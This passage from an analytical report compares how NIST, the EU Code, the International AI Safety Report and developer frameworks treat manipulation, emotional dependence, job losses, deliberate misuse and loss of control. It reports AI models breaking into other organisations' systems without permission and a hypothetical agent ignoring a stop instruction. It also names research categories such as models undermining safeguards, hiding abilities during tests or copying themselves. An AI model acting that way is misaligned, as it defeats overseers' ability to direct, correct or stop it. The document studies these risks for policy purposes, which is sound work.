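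Most of these experiments do not separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Two others that Bengio and colleagues summarise come closer to testing manipulation. In one, 1,506 people wrote about social media with suggestions from a biased AI system. Their views moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. In the other, 108 people working with long documents could earn money for doing well, but a system designed to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 points.

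A model's ability to change beliefs can also help people. In an experiment with 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories, three exchanges with an AI reduced their belief by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months. A threshold based only on how much a model can change beliefs would count that result as a danger.

### Why this does not settle the effect on elections

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants for their attention, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot for seven minutes without being paid. Those voters also hear from the other side. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that people have more to lose by changing their beliefs in real life than in an experiment.

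As a rough estimate, suppose 4 million people vote in a state and a campaign persuades 2% of them, or 80,000, to have a conversation. If 3% of those people switch candidates as a result (the 3% is a guess), 2,400 votes change sides and the margin moves by 4,800, or 0.12% of the total. That would decide only a very close race, and the opposing campaign could do the same. None of the experiments measured votes, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results give good reason not to infer votes from opinions.

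Evidence from real campaigns is consistent with small effects so far. Only about 1% of the content that social media companies flag as misleading is AI-generated, according to research cited by Bengio and colleagues, and AI companies have found little sign that people widely share the output of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel, filled its website with copied and misattributed academic work, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. They appear to have reached relatively small audiences.

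These cases are less reassuring about chatbots that people use every day. A covert operator has to find an audience, but the company that runs a popular assistant already has one. If it slanted the assistant's answers, or sold influence over them to advertisers, it could reach its users at little extra cost. The experiment with biased writing suggestions is closer to that situation than to a fake institute. Google DeepMind's threshold also doesn't cover a company's own influence over its users, since it is meant for outsiders who misuse a model.

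### Who decides what is false?

Some people object to frameworks that list misinformation as a harm, because companies that follow them would have to decide which claims are false and might suppress claims that are merely unpopular or uncertain. In February 2021, for example, Facebook began removing posts that said the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when scientists and the US government were again treating a laboratory origin as a serious possibility.

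The White House relied on a version of this objection when it told NIST to delete the word from its framework. The Supreme Court showed some of the same caution in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. Most of the justices rejected the idea that false statements lose constitutional protection simply because they are false.

Supporters of a listing can reply that much of the harm has little to do with anyone's opinions. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Federal regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, although a jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges. The regulators did not need to judge a political view. Similarly, OpenAI did not need to assess Russia's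 sovereignty to ban the accounts behind the Russian institute, because it banned them for concealing who ran it.

Provenance tools apply the same idea to content. A watermark is a hidden signal that marks an image or text as AI-generated, and a camera can attach a digital signature to show that a photograph is authentic. Neither requires anyone to judge whether the content is true. But the tools are far from reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled users can remove watermarks, and that warning labels raised people's success at spotting AI-generated videos only from 10.7% to 21.6%. Keeping records of a model's output so that investigators can trace it later would also mean storing users' private conversations.

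This reply answers the objection for fakes and hidden sponsors, but not for someone who sincerely posts a false claim under their own name, such as that a useless herb cures cancer. Provenance tools would pass the post as authentic. A framework can cover such posts only if somebody judges whether the claims are true.

Developers also have to make such judgements about what their own models say. Bengio and colleagues note that training a model to be truthful requires its developer to define truth, and that this can backfire by teaching the model subtler deceptions. But the free-speech objection is weakest for confabulation, because correcting a chatbot that gives the wrong voting date silences nobody. The White House partly accepts the need for such judgements, since its rules for federal purchases require models to be accurate, and officials cannot check accuracy without deciding what is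 true. For disputed questions, NIST's description of trustworthy information suggests a more modest standard, under which a model would separate fact from opinion, acknowledge uncertainty and show its sources. A model could meet most of that standard on the origin of Covid-19 without picking a side.

### Emotional dependence

A person can come to depend on a chatbot even if nobody has lied to them or tried to change their mind. NIST covers this dependence under Human-AI Configuration, and the Safety Report splits it between manipulation and human autonomy. The EU Code does not include it in its four required risks, though a signatory could consider it under public mental health.

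Bengio and colleagues discuss dependence on AI systems near manipulation for several reasons. Studies have found that products designed to keep people engaged, including some companion apps, can foster dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous acts. Tens of millions of people use such apps. Some users have developed delusions, and some have killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, although investigations into those cases were still under way when the report appeared. The usual training method, in which people rate a model's answers, may reward a model for telling users what they want to hear. Dependence could also make people easier to influence in other ways, because those who are attached to a system and rely on its advice are likely to resist it less.

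Emotional dependence on AI differs from manipulation because it can occur without deception. A widower who talks to a companion app every evening may know exactly what it is and prefer it to an empty house. Whether that harms him depends on what the app replaces. If he has stopped answering his daughter's calls, that is a loss, but no test of the model before release could have revealed it. Company thresholds are therefore poorly suited to this harm. OpenAI studies emotional wellbeing outside its framework, and Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold concerns people who misuse a model, so it would not cover an app that works as its maker intended.

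Developers could train models to protect users' wellbeing instead of holding their attention. They would then have to choose between what users want now, such as another hour of conversation, and what they say they want on reflection. As with misinformation, developers would be judging on someone else's behalf. They could leave more of that judgement to users by asking them in advance how much time they want to spend with the app, then testing whether the app helps them keep to it.

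## Effects on jobs and wages

NIST's twelve risks of generative AI include emotional dependence on chatbots but not job losses. Of the main documents, only the International AI Safety Report has a separate entry for employment. The 2026 edition kept that entry but dropped most other broad social effects.

| Document | Where effects on jobs appear | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | An entry under systemic risks, meaning harm from AI's wide use | A review of the evidence, with no duty for anyone |
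| NIST's general framework | Lost economic opportunity, as one possible harm to people | Each organisation decides whether to look for it |
| NIST's generative AI profile | One example and one footnote | No entry among the twelve risks |
| EU Code | "Economic security", as an example to draw on | A full assessment only if the company finds the risk systemic in the EU's sense |
| Developers' frameworks | Not among the main risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or Cohere | No threshold |

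The lack of a labour-market entry in NIST's profile is surprising, because the interim Safety Report, from which NIST borrowed part of its optional grouping, counted the labour market among its systemic risks. In a footnote, NIST observes that many studies had projected AI's effect on work but fewer had examined generative AI. A study of an online freelance market, in circulation since 2023, had already measured a fall in writing jobs after ChatGPT's release. NIST may have decided that there was too little evidence for an entry, but it accepted shaky estimates for carbon emissions.

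The EU's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions "economic stability" in a long list of additional concerns, and the final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has "economic security" instead. Neither phrase clearly refers to jobs. In EU policy, "economic security" usually means protection against dependence on foreign suppliers, so a company could consider the risk without thinking about employment. METR's sample framework, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), repeats "economic security" without explaining it.

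### Why jobs fit the lists badly

A model can make workers more productive, but whether they keep their jobs also depends on demand for their work. In a study that Bengio cited in 2025, an AI assistant raised the output of customer service agents by 14% on average. Suppose a company with 40 agents gets the same gain. If customers call as often as before, about 35 agents can do the work, and the company may cut five jobs. If cheaper service attracts 14% more calls, it needs all 40. If calls rise by 25%, it has to hire four more people. The developer could measure the 14% gain before release, but not how many customers will call.

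It can also be unclear who has been harmed. According to Bengio and colleagues, automating the expert parts of a job tends to let more people do it, but for lower wages, while automating the simpler parts tends to raise wages but reduce the number of jobs. The first change hurts experienced workers and helps newcomers, and the second does roughly the reverse.

The EU drafters published the considerations they used to choose the required risks in their second draft, and the risk to jobs would have met some of them. The interim Safety Report, one of the international documents they consulted, covered labour markets. The risk also plausibly depends on advanced capabilities, since a model that can finish a whole project threatens more jobs than one that can only draft emails. But the drafters wanted risks that a model provider could meaningfully assess, and they gave weight to harms that arrive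 quickly and are hard to reverse. Slow changes across thousands of employers fit those considerations poorly, for much the same reasons they fit capability thresholds poorly.

Most of the remedies are also beyond a developer's control. If AI shifts income from workers to shareholders, for example, only governments can change taxes in response. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He would put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose work.

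### An economic outcome or an AI risk?

Some people argue that job loss is an economic outcome, not an AI risk. The power loom put hand weavers out of work because it worked well, and a framework that listed such effects as harms would treat a product's usefulness as a fault. Past automation caused severe hardship, but many workers' real wages later rose strongly. On this view, governments should help the workers who lose out, and developers should focus on dangers that only they can prevent.

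The hardship can be severe enough to call that division of labour into question. Bengio cited studies in which people who lost their jobs involuntarily earned 5% to 30% less for up to 20 years, even after finding new work. Their risk of dying rose by 50% to 100% in the first year. If 300 of every 100,000 of these workers would normally die in a year, that increase means 150 to 300 extra deaths, several times the number that California's SB 53 requires for a catastrophe. The mortality estimate matches a study of long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s, so it may be too high for other groups. The 2026 entry on labour includes none of these figures.

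Daron Acemoglu, one of the Safety Report's senior advisers, and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that companies and governments choose whether to develop tools that replace workers or tools that make workers more valuable. Bengio and colleagues list two measures: slowing deployment so that workers can adapt, and favouring AI that creates new tasks for people. They add that it is often hard to predict whether a system will displace workers or help them, which makes the second measure difficult to enforce. History may be a poor guide if AI eventually does nearly every task more cheaply than people can. Some economists expect wages and employment to fall sharply in that case, while others expect only modest effects.

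Unions have mostly pursued the issue through contracts. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes them tell writers when material they provide is AI-generated. This protects those writers more firmly than an entry in NIST's voluntary profile would, but it does nothing for workers without a union. In the disputes over NIST's drafts and the EU Code, no prominent advocate seems to have argued for including job losses.

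According to a summary by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, the Center for AI Safety lists a corporate rush to replace human jobs under "AI race", a category of catastrophic risk in which competition pushes people to use unsafe systems or hand over control. The danger is that no one is left who can correct the AI, so the entry would not cover a clerk who loses a job to a system that works perfectly.

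The case for covering jobs is strongest in a document written for governments, because they control most of the remedies, and weaker in a framework used to decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer could still publish data on how customers use its models at work, which would help governments without requiring the company to forecast unemployment.

### What the employment data show

In 2025, Bengio had little direct evidence of AI's effects on jobs and wages. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies were "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do or help with some of their tasks, but exposure does not show that an employer has used AI or cut any jobs. In the freelance study, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Among American firms that used AI, 27% said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% reported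 any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had better evidence, but it was mixed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other research found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or risen. Built In's *Can New Graduates Compete With AI?* cites a Stanford study that estimated a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25.

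These findings are compatible. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 16% fall in their employment reduces the occupation's total employment by only about 1.3%, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation helps rule out causes that affect both equally, such as a general fall in demand. It cannot rule out every other cause, because employers who want to save money often stop hiring juniors before they dismiss experienced staff.

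A larger estimate appeared in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued on its path from 2005 to 2019. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, rather than to layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

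The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment without AI would have grown a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 than assumed, more than a third of the gap would disappear. The choice of April 2023 also matters, because ChatGPT was then only five months old and employers were still reversing the pandemic hiring boom. AI can therefore hardly explain the first part of the fall. The researchers acknowledge the hiring reversal and higher interest rates as other possible causes.

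The report's figures on job advertisements offer a better comparison. In the year to June 2026, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. But the industries that adopt AI fastest may also have hired most heavily in 2021. The report's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is a firmer causal claim than this evidence supports.

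RAISE US also has a preferred remedy, which is to help Americans train for and move into new jobs. About two dozen companies and philanthropies back this work, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Raimondo was commerce secretary when NIST, part of her department, published its profile without an entry on jobs.

Moving workers between jobs may be difficult. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, projects that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But it estimates that about 11 million people in declining occupations may need new work, and that only one in seven of them could move with little or no retraining. Bengio and colleagues found that studies of retraining had mixed results.

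It is also uncertain which workers will lose most. Ramírez and colleagues place more than 70% of declining employment in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, mainly in office support, sales and transport. In the 2025 Safety Report, exposure to language models was highest in American jobs that pay about $90,000 a year. Both findings may be right, because exposed jobs include those where AI would help workers as well as those where it would replace them, and Ramírez and colleagues also count other kinds of automation. A government that used exposure alone to decide whom to help could spend much of its money on workers whose wages were about to rise.

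### The people who label the data

AI also affects the working conditions of the people who help build it. Developers rely on workers, often in poorer countries, to label examples, clean data and rate models' answers. Bengio wrote in 2025 that this "ghost work" creates opportunities, but that workers face unstable contracts, heavy workloads and graphic material that can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. He discussed it under the research divide, not the labour market, and the 2026 edition dropped the research divide.

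*Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four participants examined data labelling for content moderation. They noted that subcontracting distances AI companies from responsibility for the workers, and that non-disclosure agreements can keep workers from seeking professional support. They also cited 2023 journalism that found Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour. The workshop did not measure current pay, so it cannot show whether conditions have improved.

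The usual reasons for leaving out job losses do not apply here, because a developer can use its contracts to require suppliers to pay workers more, limit their exposure to graphic material and provide counselling. Frameworks probably miss this harm because they mostly cover what a model might do once it exists. NIST's entry on suppliers includes careless vetting, but its definition concerns the quality and origin of components and does not mention the people who make them. Safety measures can add to the harm, since a company that wants a better filter for violent or abusive content may need people to look at more of it.

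Secrecy makes moderators' working conditions hard to check. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) investigates them using the GDPR, a law that lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. If a moderator's employer records working hours and performance scores, a request could provide evidence of those conditions even when the contracts between companies are confidential.

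### Management by algorithm

People who keep their jobs may now be managed by software. A call centre might use AI to score every conversation, set each agent's targets and recommend whom to dismiss. Employment statistics would show no harm, because the agents still have jobs. Bengio reported in 2025 that employers already used narrower AI systems to assign tasks and monitor workers, that continuous monitoring often harmed workers' wellbeing, and that many employers had not tested the systems properly. It was unclear whether general-purpose AI would extend the practice. The 2026 entry on labour does not discuss it.

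The argument that other laws cover the harm is fairly strong here, at least in Europe. The AI Act classes systems that allocate tasks or monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, and it bans most systems that infer employees' emotions. A separate directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. This requirement protects delivery riders who work through platforms, but not call-centre agents with ordinary employment contracts.

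### What developers publish about jobs

Some developers study employment outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic has published an Economic Index since February 2025, which analyses how people use Claude for different kinds of work. According to Digital Applied (2026), a business guide, later Anthropic figures showed no detectable rise in unemployment, but people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations. That second result was only marginally significant. The guide also reports that Anthropic committed $350 million in June to research and fellowships. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Such tests can indicate which occupations AI might affect, but Bengio and colleagues caution that they may not reliably predict employment or wages.

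None of this work creates a duty to delay a model's release or help displaced workers. A developer could find that its model does most of an accountant's job and still release it without breaking its safety framework. The EU Code also does not require companies to report job losses alone as serious incidents.

Governments have begun to ask employers whether automation is causing layoffs. Since March 2025, New York's form for reporting mass layoffs has included this question. An employer that stops hiring graduates without laying anyone off has nothing to report, so the jobs that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US are trying to count would not be counted on the form.

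## Deliberate misuse

All of the main documents cover deliberate misuse in some form, while only one has an entry for job losses. Misuse is easy to agree on because someone other than the developer intends the harm. A company can list it without admitting that its model is faulty, and a government can treat it as a matter of crime or national security.

Deliberate misuse covers two very different problems. One is misuse that could kill thousands of people or shut down hospitals and power grids, such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack. These attacks are rare, and much of the evidence about AI's role in them comes from tests. The other is everyday abuse, such as fraud with cloned voices, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and synthetic child abuse material. Each case harms fewer people, but there are already many victims, and the software is often cheap and several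 years old.

### Which documents cover both

| Document | Weapons and major cyberattacks | Fraud and abusive images |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Entries on CBRN weapons and information security | An entry on abusive images; impersonation comes under information integrity |
| 2026 Safety Report | Entries on biological and chemical risks and on cyberattacks | One entry on AI-generated content and criminal activity |
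| NIST's draft misuse guidance | In scope, with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Abusive images in scope, with no appendix |
| EU Code | Two of the four required risks | Abusive images are examples to draw on |
| Frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | Weapons at all six, cyberattacks at most | Not among the main risks |
| Cohere's framework | Malware | Child abuse material |
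| California's SB 53 | Covered above 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Only theft or extortion on that scale by an AI system acting without oversight |

Documents that only inform or advise cover both problems, while those that commit a company to testing a model or withholding it mostly cover the first.

Part of the reason is that capability thresholds don't work well for abusive images, because almost any image generator can make a sexual picture. Products differ mainly in how well they block such requests. Testing is also difficult, because a tester who produces child abuse material may be committing a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let authorised testers check whether models can produce this material.

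### Marginal risk

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, applies only to marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. If 2 in 100 determined novices could complete a dangerous task with a search engine and 3 in 100 could do it with a model, the model's marginal risk is one extra success per 100 novices, even though all three successful novices used the model. NIST also tells developers to count increases in an attack's scale or frequency and reductions in its cost.

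How much a model adds to the risk of misuse depends on what the developer compares it with. Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection ran a small trial comparing an early version with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. The trial tested whether the early version gave a novice more help in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant, that the trial covered one pathogen and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

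Comparing a new model with an existing one is reasonable if everyone can use the existing one, but it misses the gradual build-up that OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is meant to catch. If five companies in turn each release a model that raises a novice's chances by 10% over the previous one, the total increase is 61%.

### The evidence on biological weapons

NIST wrote in its July 2024 generative AI profile that language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" with biological threats. Results from later studies were more varied, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects many of them.

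| Study | Task | Result with AI, compared with working without it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 teams, 2024 | Planning an attack on paper | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Planning on paper | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 57 novices, 2026 | Computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 153 novices, 2026 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |

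Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

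Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

People often attribute results like these to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and cannot get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation. Its review of the participants' conversations with the models found that the models had often given wrong advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice held the novices back, newer models could help them more. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and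 Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, since the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

NIST's 2024 statement is therefore out of date for planning and computer work. It was roughly right about laboratory work with mid-2025 models, but nobody has published a trial of similar size with current models.

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. It released the weaker Sonnet 4 without them. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies made similar decisions that year. In its profile, NIST looked for evidence that models helped with such weapons, but these decisions put the burden on companies to show that their models still did not.

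Outside testers can influence such releases. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology but finds no clear jump in capability over earlier models. An early version, tested with its outer filters off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

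### The evidence on cyberattacks

Hacking tests resemble the real crime more closely than biology tests do. Breaking into a practice network takes much the same skills as breaking into a real one, and neither requires a laboratory. In 2024 NIST could cite only reports that language models had found some software flaws and written code to exploit them. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated its model Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, and models from several companies had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

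Those intrusions are strong evidence of the models' ability, but they were not misuse in the usual sense, because nobody had asked the models to break in. According to Bengio and colleagues, evidence of misuse comes mainly from AI companies' own security teams, which have found criminals and groups linked to governments using AI in cyber operations. The marginal risk is harder to judge than the models' ability, because skilled attackers already had good tools and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Organisations that are slow to install repairs benefit little from this.

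### NIST's misuse guidance

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, published a first draft of NIST's guide on misuse in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Both cover "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The guide recommends that developers describe who might misuse a model and how, estimate the harm, test the model and its safeguards, and keep monitoring it after release. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

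NIST's first draft excluded risks "such as bias, discrimination, and hallucination". CDT and Data & Society (2024), two nonprofits, objected that people can also misuse a model to discriminate, and that leaving this out could signal to developers that abuse of marginalised groups matters less. They have a point, because if intent defines misuse, a landlord who sets up a model to turn away tenants of one religion is misusing it, just as a hacker would be. NIST could answer that its subject was public safety, but it had included intimate images, which also harm people one at a time.

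EPIC's *Comments to NIST on Managing the Risks of Misuse* (2024) argues that attackers can exploit a model's biases, for example to disrupt financial markets. This is a reason to secure models against tampering, but that security does little for people whom a biased model treats unfairly even when no one attacks it.

Others wanted to change which models the guide covered. In comments with the same title as the draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested excluding models that produce only images, because these do not apply "across a wide range of contexts". They also suggested extending parts of the guide to biological design tools, which are specialised scientific models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) pointed out that some biological models fall outside the definition.

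The first suggestion shows how a framework's definition of covered models can exclude models used to cause the harms it lists. NIST named intimate images and child abuse material as current harms, and image generators are the obvious tools for making them. The existing definition already excludes many image generators because it requires at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, have about one billion.

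NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says that more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. The second draft gives more weight to marginal risk, as Abbate and Lekas of a software industry association had requested, and adds long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. NIST also replaced the words about bias with a statement that the guide does not address all important risks. The scope did not widen, but CDT (2025) accepted it on the understanding that developers would manage the excluded risks under NIST's other guidance. CDT added that planning, testing and monitoring for misuse would also help with many of those risks.

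### From safety institute to standards center

On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticizes the use of national security to justify "censorship and regulations". CAISI was to test models under voluntary agreements and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence in U.S. adversaries' AI systems.

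In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk to speed and competition. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement reported by MacKenzie. Carson seems to have been right about continuity on weapons and hacking, since the tests NIST described in March 2026 cover much the same topics as the old institute's guidance.

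The change matters more for everyday abuse, because the institute's draft guide had named intimate images and child abuse material and the new remit mentions neither. The department apparently used "demonstrable" to mean dangers that an expert can demonstrate by testing a model. The word is odd for this selection, because abusive images have far more demonstrated victims than AI-assisted biological weapons do. Britain renamed its institute the same year but kept fraud and child sexual abuse in its remit, so a focus on security does not have to exclude them.

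### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That figure includes pictures of people in underwear or revealing swimwear, and may include some that nobody objected to. The New York Times estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

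xAI's safety framework did not cover this harm, but it did cap how often a system could answer restricted requests, at fewer than 1 in 20. A similar test for undressing photographs would have been quick and cheap. The limit itself would have had to be much stricter, because if 3 million people had made such requests, a failure rate of 1 in 20 would still have produced 150,000 images.

xAI's usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. But a usage policy sets rules for customers, and xAI's own product was carrying out the requests in public.

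The law covered some of this misuse. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but a picture of a woman in a bikini usually falls outside its definition. Its requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours did not take effect until May 2026. In Britain, sharing such images was already illegal, but making them became an offence only in February 2026. Regulators in Britain, California and the EU opened investigations in January, and X restricted the feature in the middle of that month, after the images had spread.

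Grok's ability to undress people in photographs was hardly new, but the increase in scale would count as marginal risk under NIST's draft guide. Programs that did this were already common, and NIST had noted in 2024 that they had grown from niche forums into large online businesses. Grok removed the need to find such a program, and it published the result where the victim's friends and colleagues could see it.

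### Do weapons crowd out victims?

Critics of the short lists say that focusing on weapons takes attention away from abuse that is already harming people. Defenders answer that police, courts and regulators can deal with fraud and abusive images, while only the developer can check whether an unreleased model would help someone make a weapon.

The Grok case weakens the defenders' argument about ordinary law, because the law acted only after the images had spread and did not reach all of them. The defenders' other claim is stronger but goes too far. Biological weapons are also illegal, and NIST observes that controls on dangerous materials may affect the risk more than a model's abilities do. Still, prosecuting someone after a pandemic would do little good, so prevention matters more there than for most crimes.

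The attention that weapons deserve also depends on how much AI raises the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and AI raises it to 1.2 in 1,000, that adds 200 expected deaths a year. If AI doubles it, that adds 1,000. Neither figure can be compared directly with the harm of millions of humiliating pictures, and the trials so far don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

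Work on weapons and work on sexualized images compete for resources less than the argument implies. Hong and colleagues needed a fully equipped laboratory and 39 sessions to study one biological question. Checking whether a chatbot will turn a photograph of a consenting adult into a nude image takes a few minutes, so a developer could set a limit on such failures without diverting much effort from its work on weapons.

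## Loss of control

If people could no longer direct or stop an AI system, it could do as much damage as a weapon without anyone intending it. The main documents treat this risk differently. NIST left it out of its list of twelve generative AI risks, while the Safety Report classifies it as a malfunction. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess it, and developers divide it among several categories with different names.

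### What counts as losing control

The documents also define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues use the strictest definition, counting only cases in which people could hardly ever regain control. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first brief dealt with this subject, gives a broader definition in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

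| Document | Where the risk appears | Wording | Does a brief lapse count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | No entry | None | Not applicable |
| 2026 Safety Report | Malfunctions | Systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" | No |
| EU Code | One of four required risks | People can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | On the wording, yes |
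| UN panel's brief | The subject of the brief | People "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system" | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | One route to a catastrophic risk | A model evades the control of its developer or user | Only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to pay claims. The agent starts approving payments that it should refer to staff, and it ignores an instruction to stop. Engineers need six hours to shut it down. The agency could not reliably stop the agent during that time, so the event fits the UN panel's definition and the wording of the EU Code. The Safety Report would treat it as a reliability problem, because the engineers regained control with modest effort.

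Now suppose the agent works well for ten years, and the agency gradually dismisses the caseworkers who know how to assess a claim. Managers can still switch the agent off, but then claimants would not be paid. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of dependence "passive" loss of control. A footnote excludes it from their entry on loss of control and refers readers to the entry on human autonomy, which discusses some similar scenarios. The EU and UN definitions probably exclude it too, since the managers can still give orders and shut the system down. A society could therefore give up much of its practical control over AI without meeting any of these definitions.

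The Safety Report's "malfunction" label also fits loosely, because it suggests an accident. Bengio and colleagues include systems that someone deliberately designs or instructs to undermine human control. That person might be malicious, believe that people should have less control over AI, or have become attached to a system and want to free it from restrictions.

Among the developers, Meta and xAI call the risk "loss of control", Microsoft lists advanced autonomy, and Anthropic lists sabotage by AI systems. Google DeepMind covers the risk that misaligned models, which do not reliably do what people intend, might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

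OpenAI's main category in this area is AI that improves itself. In its 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level if it helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. A perfectly obedient model could meet that test. The behaviours closest to loss of control, such as a model undermining safeguards, hiding abilities during tests or copying itself to other computers, are only research categories, which have no thresholds.

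### Three meanings of "speculative"

People who object to listing loss of control often call it speculative, and NIST's demand for existing evidence excludes speculative risks. The word can mean at least three things:

- **No mechanism:** nobody can explain how the harm would come about.
- **No observed instance:** there is an explanation, but nobody has seen it happen.
- **No severe instance:** it has happened, but never with serious results.

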